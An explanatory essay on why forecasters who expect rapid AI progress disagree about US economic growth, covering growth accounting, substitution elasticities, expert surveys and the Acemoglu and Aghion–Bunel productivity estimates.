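# Why people who expect rapid AI progress disagree about economic growth

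## Growth rates, productivity and how AI enters them

Forecasters who expect artificial intelligence to improve quickly disagree widely about its effect on economic growth, the yearly percentage change in a country's output. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists who on average gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year, roughly the recent pace. Moll and Imas (2026), economists who call themselves "extremely bullish on AI", suggest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They contrast this with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent, and with an essay by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner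 that puts 30 percent within reach in the coming decade.

### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is the same total with price changes taken out. The two can move quite differently. In the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), US GDP in current dollars rose at an annual rate of 6.2 percent and real GDP at 4.3 percent; the rest was higher prices. (BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the US accounts. An annual rate is what a full year would show if the quarter's pace held, so output in those three months actually rose by about 1 percent.)

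GDP per person is GDP divided by population. If real GDP grows 2.4 percent and the population 0.5 percent, GDP per person grows about 1.9 percent. The usual historical benchmark for fast American growth is the post-war boom, when real GDP grew 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so 4 percent growth today would raise GDP per person faster than the boom did.

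Karger and colleagues use a baseline of 2.39 percent for current growth, which they label 2021 to 2025. But in their appendix, the point marked January 2025 covers 2020 to 2024, which includes both the pandemic slump and the rebound. A window that really began in 2021 would include the rebound but not the slump, giving a higher average. So "about 2.4 percent" is a fair round number for recent growth, but the decimals are not reliable. BEA put growth at 2.1 percent in calendar 2025. Its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) gives annual rates of 2.5 and 2.2 percent for the first two quarters of 2026.

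Even these figures get revised. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, so the earlier estimate of 2.1 percent for 2025 may have changed. Figures for single quarters change more. BEA raised its figure for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 to 4.3 percent between its advance and second estimates. That increase of 0.9 percentage points is more than some economists expect AI to add to growth in a whole year.

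### Levels and rates

A growth rate of 10 percent sounds like a somewhat livelier version of 4 percent. It isn't, because growth compounds. Moll and Imas recommend starting from the other end: decide how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then work back to the rate. If output multiplies by a factor *M* over *T* years, the yearly rate *g* is

$$g = M^{1/T} - 1$$

Doubling in 15 years therefore takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold increase in the same period takes 16.6 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the growth rates that come up most often in the dispute.

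| Growth per year | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 29 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 4.7% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | 7 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 | 2.6 |

Moll and Imas add that growth would not speed up all at once, and that a slow start means later growth must be faster to reach the same output. If output is to double in 15 years but grows only 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

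A technology can also raise the level of output once without changing the long-run growth rate. If AI eventually makes the economy 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gain is spread evenly over a decade, growth will be about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then return to its earlier rate. Someone who forecasts "10 percent more output" and someone who forecasts "one extra point of growth" may therefore expect the same thing for that decade and disagree only about growth afterward.

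### Growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when workers get more or better equipment, when the workforce becomes more skilled or experienced, and when firms get more out of the people and machines they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate that last part: output per combined unit of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of the two inputs, with each input weighted by its share of total costs. Written in growth rates, this becomes the growth-accounting identity:

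output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output in the private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Labour input combines hours worked with changes in the make-up of the workforce. The release's figures are consistent with a capital share of about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. Capital therefore contributed 0.4 × 2.7, or 1.1 points, and labour 0.6 × 1.1, or 0.7 points. That leaves a little over 0.8 points for TFP, and BLS reports 0.8.

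TFP is therefore a remainder that nobody observes directly. BLS says it reflects technological change, efficiency, returns to scale, the movement of resources between firms and "other factors". TFP growth also varies from year to year, and was 1.5 percent in 2024 and roughly half that in 2025. The sector these figures cover excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and private households, so an extra point of TFP growth there directly adds less than a point to GDP growth.

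Over long periods the identity has a consequence that sits behind much of the argument about AI. Firms tend to invest a fairly steady fraction of output, so over decades capital grows about as fast as output does. Setting the two growth rates equal and rearranging gives

$$\text{output growth} = \frac{\text{TFP growth}}{\text{labour share}} + \text{labour growth}$$

With the 2025 figures, this is 0.8 / 0.6 + 1.1, or 2.4 percent, close to the recent baseline for the whole economy. If machines took over so much work that labour's share of costs, the divisor, fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the same TFP growth would eventually produce growth of about 9 percent, because the economy could produce and accumulate most of what production needs. This would take a long time, since in the standard model the approach to the new rate slows as the labour share falls. This is why Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit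 growth is coming, insist that standard growth theory does not rule it out.

### Where AI shows up

AI enters these accounts in several places. Data centres, chips and software are capital. When a firm buys them, the purchase adds to GDP immediately as investment, but BEA subtracts imports, so buying a server built abroad has no net effect on GDP at the time. The equipment then counts as capital input for as long as it is in use. If AI helps people produce more than the cost of the equipment can explain, the extra output is counted in TFP. If AI replaces workers, hours fall and capital's share of costs rises. If AI speeds up research, TFP growth may rise some years later.

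It is hard to separate these channels in the 2025 figures. Labour productivity grew 2.2 percent, and BLS attributes 0.9 points of that to more capital per hour, 0.4 to the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to TFP (the parts don't sum to the total because of rounding). Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, takes this as a sign that capital spending, including on AI, held productivity up while efficiency gains faded. That is a reasonable reading, but the contribution of capital per hour also fell, from 1.1 points in 2024, and was only slightly larger than TFP's in 2025. BLS's preliminary figures for the latest year also sort capital into 6 types of asset, compared with 90 for earlier years, so they cannot isolate AI equipment.

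Growth accounting weights each input's growth by its share of costs, so an input can grow very fast without the economy doing so. According to the BLS, American businesses' real stock of computers and related equipment grew 28.6 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, and the wider category of information processing equipment grew 13.6 percent a year. Yet information processing equipment contributed only about half a percentage point to annual labour productivity growth of 2.2 percent, because it made up roughly 4 percent of costs. For AI to move GDP through the capital term, it has to become a large part of what firms spend on production. Otherwise, its effect has to come through TFP.

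### From capability to output

A growth forecast for AI depends on what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how that use affects measured output. Karger and colleagues describe such forecasts as unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through firms and households. To try to separate the two, they limited their 2030 scenarios to what AI systems can do, counting a capability only if a system has it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or difficulty fitting AI into existing organisations could delay its use.

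Customer service shows the difference between an AI system's capability, its use and its effect on output. Suppose a system can handle any call that a human agent can. A bank might still route only a third of its calls to the system, because the bank's records are in old software or because some customers insist on a person. The bank saves wages on the calls the system handles, but GDP rises only if lower prices bring in more customers or the former agents produce something else. If the agents don't find other work, the country may produce no more than before, even though the bank's costs have fallen.

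Because the steps multiply, moderate disagreements at each one produce a huge disagreement in the result. In an invented example, two forecasters agree that AI could do tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy's costs. One expects firms to use it on a third of those tasks and save 30 percent on each, which cuts total costs by 0.3 × 1/3 × 0.3, or 3 percent. The other expects firms to use it on all of them and save 90 percent, which cuts total costs by 27 percent, nine times as much, even though both agree about what the technology could do.

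When cost savings are small, output rises by about as much as costs fall. This approximation fails when savings are large. Once some kinds of work become almost free, the effect on output depends on how far firms and buyers can shift towards that work and how much they still need everything else.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because many cooks switch to margarine when butter gets expensive. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero. A workshop with 100 frames and 40 wheels can build 20 bicycles, and extra frames would not let it build more. If machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising their ratio of machines to workers by 5 percent, the elasticity between the two is about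 0.5.

The standard formula that builds this idea in is the constant-elasticity production function, often shortened to CES. With two inputs it reads

$$Y = \left[\,a\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,Z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *Y* is output, *X* and *Z* are the two inputs, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. In the AI debate *X* might be the work that AI speeds up and *Z* the work that it does not. At exactly σ = 1 the exponents break down, and the formula turns into *Y* = *X*<sup>*a*</sup> *Z*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

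Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies *X* by ten while *Z* stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so output is 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for higher elasticities and for a hundredfold increase. Its last column gives *X*'s share of total cost after the tenfold increase, if each input earns what it adds to output.

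| Elasticity σ | Output when *X* rises 10-fold | Output when *X* rises 100-fold | Cost share of *X* after the 10-fold rise (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 76% |

With σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however large *X* becomes. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input puts a ceiling on output, and the work AI does not do acts as a weak link. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

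The last column connects the formula to growth accounting, which weights each input by its share of costs. When σ is below 1, the input that AI makes abundant takes a shrinking share of total costs, so each further percent of growth in that input adds less to output growth. When σ is above 1, its share rises as it grows. Capital's share could then rise, and labour's fall, in the way that makes the growth rate in the long-run formula increase sharply.

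It is easy to lose track of which two things an elasticity of substitution relates. Jones and Tonetti, in their work on automation and US growth, treat the economy as a set of complementary tasks, meaning that the elasticity between tasks is below 1. Within each task, though, machines and people are perfect substitutes. In their model, a machine can therefore take over a worker's entire task while total output remains limited by the tasks that only people can do.

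## What the forecasts say

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, most of them for roughly the next ten years. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points, from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The highest is 30 points, from a model by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ten of the fourteen are 1.5 points or less, and they come mostly from economists at universities, banks and public bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

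Figures from inside the AI industry, such as Amodei's 10 to 15 percent, start much higher. But not all the forecasts follow this split between economists and AI insiders. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote two of the four high estimates in the collection: 2.8 points with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, and 18 points with Donghyun Suh. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimates 2.5 points. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, has said that he does not personally expect the U.S. economy to grow 30 percent a year over the next decade.

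The fourteen numbers don't all measure the same thing, though none of the corrections for this comes close to closing the gap between them. Some are for GDP, some for labour productivity and some for TFP, and one point of extra TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by more than a point, because firms invest more as output rises. The OECD's 2024 estimate appears in the collection as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth, and its 2025 estimate as 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth. The OECD had also stated the 2024 result as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, so only the upper end rose in the six months between the estimates, although the listed figures make the forecast seem to have doubled. The 18 and the 30 are total growth rates, so two or three points should be subtracted from each to get the addition to growth. The IMF and European Central Bank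 estimates are for Europe, and Epoch's is for the world.

The number of low forecasts is misleading because several of them use the same method. The IMF and the European Central Bank applied Acemoglu's method to European data, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got one of their two results by putting different numbers into his formula. The BIS assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points, based on the Goldman Sachs and Baily papers in the same collection, and then calculated the effect on GDP. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is their result for a scenario in which AI automates all work within 20 years.

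### A survey with common scenarios

Karger and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking every respondent about the same country, years and measures. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Most of them ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

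The survey took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3 percent) finished, and the researchers then removed those who did not meet their criteria. Of the 69 economists, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and only two came from the list of famous economists. They were younger and more often European than the people invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent, but the results changed little. The weighting can't correct for any difference in views between economists who will spend a working day on a survey about AI and those who won't.

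Each respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
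- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

For all of these forecasts, the survey requires AI to match people on price and reliability, so a robot that could clean any house for 500 dollars an hour would not count.

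Respondents then gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for the real world. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These are the probabilities that each of three scenarios would be the closest match. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could only choose the slow scenario. Someone who expected AI to be excellent at programming but useless at housework had to decide which mattered more.

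The growth questions came in two forms. An unconditional forecast accounts for everything the forecaster thinks may happen, and a conditional forecast assumes that a particular scenario has come true. The table gives each group's median central forecast for US real GDP growth. The 2030 columns show average yearly growth from 2025 to 2029, and the 2050 columns show it from 2045 to 2049.

| Group | 2030, unconditional | 2030, if rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, if rapid |
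|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts for 2030 barely differ, and even the AI experts expect growth of less than 4 percent in the rapid scenario. The only large gap is for 2050 in that scenario, where the AI experts' median is almost two percentage points above the economists'.

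### Are the economists contradicting themselves?

Economists who give AI a better-than-even chance of at least moderate progress, and then forecast ordinary growth, seem to be holding two views that don't fit. A rough calculation shows that they do fit. The economists' medians for 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid. Weighting each by its probability gives

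$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

which is their unconditional forecast. The same sum for 2050 gives 2.6, against an actual answer of 2.5.

If the economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast for the next few years would rise by only 0.8 points, to 3.3 percent. They expect growth to be 1.3 points a year higher in a world where AI can, in Karger and colleagues' summary, run a business as well as a competent chief executive than in one where it is a useful assistant. They expected a federal "Manhattan Project for AI", spending some 120 billion dollars a year on research and infrastructure, to add only 0.2 points to growth by 2030. This is why, in the survey's statistical breakdown, most of the disagreement among experts is about AI's economic effects rather than its pace.

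The check works less well for the AI experts. Weighting their scenario medians the same way gives 2.8 percent for 2030 and 3.7 percent for 2050, but their unconditional medians were 2.5 and 3.0 percent. This may be partly because medians don't combine the way averages do, especially when some outcomes are extreme.

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to growth of 30 percent a year and a 90 percent chance to growth of 2.5 percent. Her median forecast is 2.5 percent, because more than half of the probability is on that outcome. Her mean forecast is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2.5, or 5.25 percent. On a chart of medians, she looks the same as someone who is sure that growth will stay at 2.5 percent, though she sees a one in ten chance of growth 12 times as fast.

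For the unconditional and rapid forecasts, Karger and colleagues asked respondents for a central figure, a low figure that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. These answers reflect many of the unlikely outcomes that respondents had in mind, but not all of them. If the invented forecaster lowered her chance of 30 percent growth from 10 percent to 9, her low, central and high answers would all be 2.5 percent. When the researchers pooled the answers into a single distribution for each group, they also capped growth at 10 percent so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the measure of spread. With her original 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, the cap would lower her mean from 5.25 to 3.25 percent.

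The forecasts cover a wide range. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the economists' median low figure was 1.0 percent and their median high figure was 7.0 percent. The AI experts' were 2.3 and 9.3 percent. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more, while the economists' 75th percentile was 4.5 percent. Some of the AI experts' forecasts were well above the 10 percent cap. The AI experts' median of 5.3 percent therefore comes from a group that includes people who expect something like the post-war boom and people who expect several times that.

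### The reasons they gave

Respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify recurring themes and tag each occurrence, and they checked the themes by hand. In the economists' explanations of their GDP forecasts, the most frequent themes were AI's effect on productivity, the historical growth trend, delays while firms adopt AI and reorganise, economic and political headwinds, extreme outcomes in the rapid scenario, and a shrinking workforce.

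They most often cited slow and uneven diffusion as the reason such a powerful technology would do so little for growth. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. One economist wrote of 2030, "Power plants and robots need to be built first."

That is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030, because the survey defines the rapid scenario by what AI can do at the end of that year, when hardly any firms would have had time to use it. It is a weaker reason for 2050. By then the technology would have been available for about twenty years, yet the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is only 0.2 points higher than for 2030. A boom in the 2030s that faded by 2045 could explain this. The survey covered only the periods ending in 2030 and 2050, so its results don't rule that out. Some respondents did expect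 a temporary lift, like the one from information technology in the late 1990s.

The headwinds were trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. These would lower growth in all three scenarios, so they help to explain why the forecasts are low but not why growth in the rapid scenario is so close to growth in the slow one. People leaving the workforce because of AI can help to explain that, because it happens mainly in the rapid scenario. The economists expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050 if progress was rapid, compared with 59.2 percent if it was slow. That difference lowers workforce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over 25 years.

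Economists also pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the time it takes to build data centres. This seems to conflict with the cost rule, because if chips were so scarce that firms could not afford to run AI in place of people, AI would not be as cheap as people and the scenario would not have come true. A respondent could still reasonably think that the first million robots might be cheap and the next hundred million slow to arrive.

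Some economists doubted that a rich country could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has. Others thought the rapid scenario might end in war, social collapse or the loss of human control over AI, which would cut growth or end it.

The groups gave somewhat different reasons for their forecasts. Superforecasters were the only group whose leading reason was the historical trend. AI policy professionals mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more often than any other group. AI industry professionals and superforecasters were more likely than the others to mention diminishing returns from AI when explaining their TFP forecasts. The fifth of respondents with the highest unconditional forecasts for 2030 often wrote that AI would produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything slowing growth. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure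 in such a world, and a few doubted that the United States would still exist.

### What the productivity answers imply

The survey also asked about TFP and labour productivity, and comparing the two reveals an assumption that is easy to miss in the GDP figures. In the long-run growth formula, labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by labour's share of costs. Dividing forecast TFP growth by forecast labour productivity growth therefore gives the labour share at which the two forecasts are consistent.

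| Median forecast for 2050, if rapid | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth | Implied labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.63 |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 3.5% | 0.63 |

Workers' share of income in the BLS figures for 2025 was about 0.6. Taken at face value, the economists' answers describe an economy in which machines surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier, yet workers still receive about the same share of income as they do now. The AI experts expect the same TFP growth as the economists but more output, because their answers allow capital to contribute more to production.

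This inference is rough because the medians come from separate questions, and forecasters did not have to check that their answers fitted this formula, which may not hold while an economy is changing quickly. The AI experts also disagreed much more about TFP than the economists did, with a quarter of them at 5 percent or more. But the economists' other medians give the same ratio: the 2050 figures without any scenario are 1.5 and 2.5, a ratio of 0.6, and both pairs for 2030 also give about 0.6. In standard theory, a falling labour share is one of the main ways for growth to reach double digits, so it matters a good deal that it is missing from the typical economist's numbers.

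### Against the official forecasts

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is far below Epoch's 30 percent but higher than nearly all the forecasts that governments and banks publish. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine other forecasts for 2025 to 2029. The White House budget office forecast 2.8 percent. The other eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent and came from the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, the Conference Board (a business research group) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For 2045 to 2049, they found only two comparable forecasts, of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, both below the economists' 2.5 percent.

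The official figures for the late 2020s are about the same as the 2.0 percent the economists expect in the slow scenario. Some of the extra half point in the economists' overall forecast is probably an allowance for faster AI progress. But the economists also forecast 2.0 percent for the late 2040s in the slow scenario, well above both long-run official figures, so they must disagree with the official forecasters about something besides AI. The economists saw historical data alongside each question, and may have given more weight to recent growth of about 2.4 percent than the agencies, which build their long-run projections around an ageing population.

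TFP gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves out the size of the workforce. The CBO expects TFP to grow 0.8 percent a year in the late 2020s and 1.1 percent in the late 2040s. The economists' median forecasts were 1.2 and 1.5 percent, 0.4 points higher in both periods. Their long-run forecast is about half a point above recent TFP growth of 0.97 percent. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added roughly 0.65 points. So even the economists' unconditional forecast implies a boost roughly like that boom's, though slightly smaller, that would still be under way twenty years from now.

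Small differences in growth add up over 25 years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress than under their unconditional forecast.

More recent official forecasts have gone up because of AI, but for a different reason. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of up to 3 percent for the year and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Mediafax's *Investițiile în IA susțin creșterea economică globală*. The 2027 forecast was 0.2 percentage points higher than in April, and the IMF attributed the increase to investment in AI infrastructure. Building data centres and selling the equipment for them adds to GDP whether or not the data centres ever make anyone more productive.

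### The same questions to a second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic co-authors, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer questions about AI every month. It gave LEAP a shorter version of the survey from 9 February to 2 March 2026, and Karger and colleagues compared the two sets of answers. The table shows the medians for economists, so the probabilities differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

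| Economists' median answer | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 40% | 25% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Growth to 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth to 2050, if rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely, but their growth forecast for 2030 was identical. This is unsurprising because their median forecast was 2.3 percent in the slow scenario and 3.0 percent in the rapid one, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.07 points (0.1 × 0.7) to the growth forecast. Because the gap between scenarios is so small, news about AI capabilities can hardly change the forecast. The forecasts for 2050 are half a point higher in LEAP, which is a real difference but still far from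 explosive growth.

LEAP also surveyed a separate group of 51 computer scientists, whose median growth forecasts in the rapid scenario were 5.0 percent for 2030 and 5.5 percent for 2050. The medians for LEAP's AI experts were 4.0 and 6.0 percent, and a quarter of them expected at least 11 percent for 2050. It isn't clear why LEAP's members gave more weight to rapid progress than respondents to the main survey did. They are different people, and they answered in February, while some respondents to the main survey answered the previous October, before several months of further AI progress.

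### Surveys and forecasts since then

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress in AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute found in September 2025 that subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI systems, as it notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of predictions with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done so by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI, had forecast fast progress but says his own numbers were also too low.

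The superforecasters may have changed their forecasts since then. In a LEAP survey that opened in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

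This record is a reason to raise the odds of the rapid scenario. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the economy would grow in that scenario, which is where the large disagreement is. Nobody can score those conditional forecasts yet, because the rapid scenario hasn't happened.

Expectations about the wider world have moved less. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which roughly four in five people in every group thought that life at the end of 2030 would not be very different from 2026. The question was not about GDP, and an economy growing at 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would probably look much the same to most people. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 69 percent of chief economists in an August 2026 World Economic Forum survey expected AI to deliver meaningful productivity gains. That result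 is also hard to turn into a number, because someone forecasting 0.3 points and someone forecasting 3 points could both give that answer.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said US GDP could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, a figure EconoTimes used in its headline. He was describing conditions resembling a technological singularity, meaning runaway AI progress, and he called the idea outlandish. The US economy now produces a little over 30 trillion dollars a year, so if he meant current dollars, it would have to grow by about 8 percent a year, including inflation. That is well below the 10 to 15 percent real growth that Amodei has talked about.

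In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* reported that the economist Gad Levanon expected growth to average 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there was no recession. The survey's economists had expected roughly that much growth only if AI progress was rapid. The same article describes a wager on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the terms as four to one against such a rise. At those odds, betting on it makes money on average only if its probability is above 20 percent, so whoever took that side presumably thinks it is.

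## The case for a small, one-off gain

Several of the low forecasts use the same method. An economist estimates which tasks AI can make cheaper, how many of those tasks firms will use it for, and how much firms will save on each. The result is a one-off gain in productivity, after which growth returns to its old rate.

The best-known version is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated as a working paper in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise US TFP by about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. That adds about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, too little to detect in the yearly figures.

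### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce what it did before with 1 percent fewer resources (0.05 × 0.2), so with the same resources it can produce about 1 percent more. More generally, under Hulten's theorem, a small improvement in one task raises TFP by the size of the improvement times the task's share of GDP.

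This seems to ignore everything that happens next. Some bookkeepers move to other jobs, and firms order more bookkeeping because it is cheaper. But if the economy was efficient to begin with, the last worker in each job was already adding about as much value as the last worker in any other, so moving a few of them changes output very little. For many tasks at once, the theorem reads

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i \omega_i \, a_i$$

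where ω<sub>i</sub> is the share of GDP that goes on task *i* and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the proportional fall in its cost. The left-hand side is roughly the percentage rise in TFP.

The formula has no elasticity of substitution. It also doesn't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one, because the task gets cheaper either way. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from a research institute at Anthropic, that the formula holds for any efficient economy in which doubling every input doubles output. But it is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small improvements.

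### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu breaks the sum into four parts:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those where AI pays × labour saving × labour share of costs

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

The 19.9 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted work as exposed if a language model could greatly cut the time it takes. The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because better data on costs were available for it. They found that at current prices, using AI would save US firms money in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do.

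The 27 percent is the average gain from two experiments. In one, an AI assistant made customer service staff 14 percent more productive, and the other found a 40 percent gain on professional writing tasks. The calculation includes the labour share because AI saves workers' time but not the other costs of a task, such as equipment.

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6 percent, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of the economy's work that AI will affect within a decade. In Fortune (2024), he puts the TFP gain at 0.66 percent. The change from 0.7 comes from a slightly lower labour share, 0.535, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lists the inputs to several forecasts.

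Acemoglu thinks that even 0.7 percent may be too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. As AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains, an easy task, such as transcribing audio, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and the result. Diagnosing a cough is hard because the right answer depends on a great deal of context, and it may never become clear whether the doctor got it right. A system that learns from what doctors did can imitate the average doctor, but its training doesn't show it how to do better. Allowing for hard tasks, Acemoglu lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent. In *Fortune*, he says that physicians could benefit from AI in diagnosis, but only from much more reliable models.

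### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula and his labour share, and change the other three inputs:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.57 \approx 0.068$$

That is 6.8 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's strongest objection is to the 23 percent, the share of exposed tasks in which AI would pay at one moment's prices. Using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had also calculated how the share would rise as costs fell. If costs fall 22 percent a year, one estimate of the recent decline in computing costs, AI would pay in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halve every year, the share reaches about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel used 50 percent for their own estimate.

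For the labour saving, they add a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. They also use about 25 percent for the customer service staff, whose gains grew after the first month. The average of the three is 40 percent.

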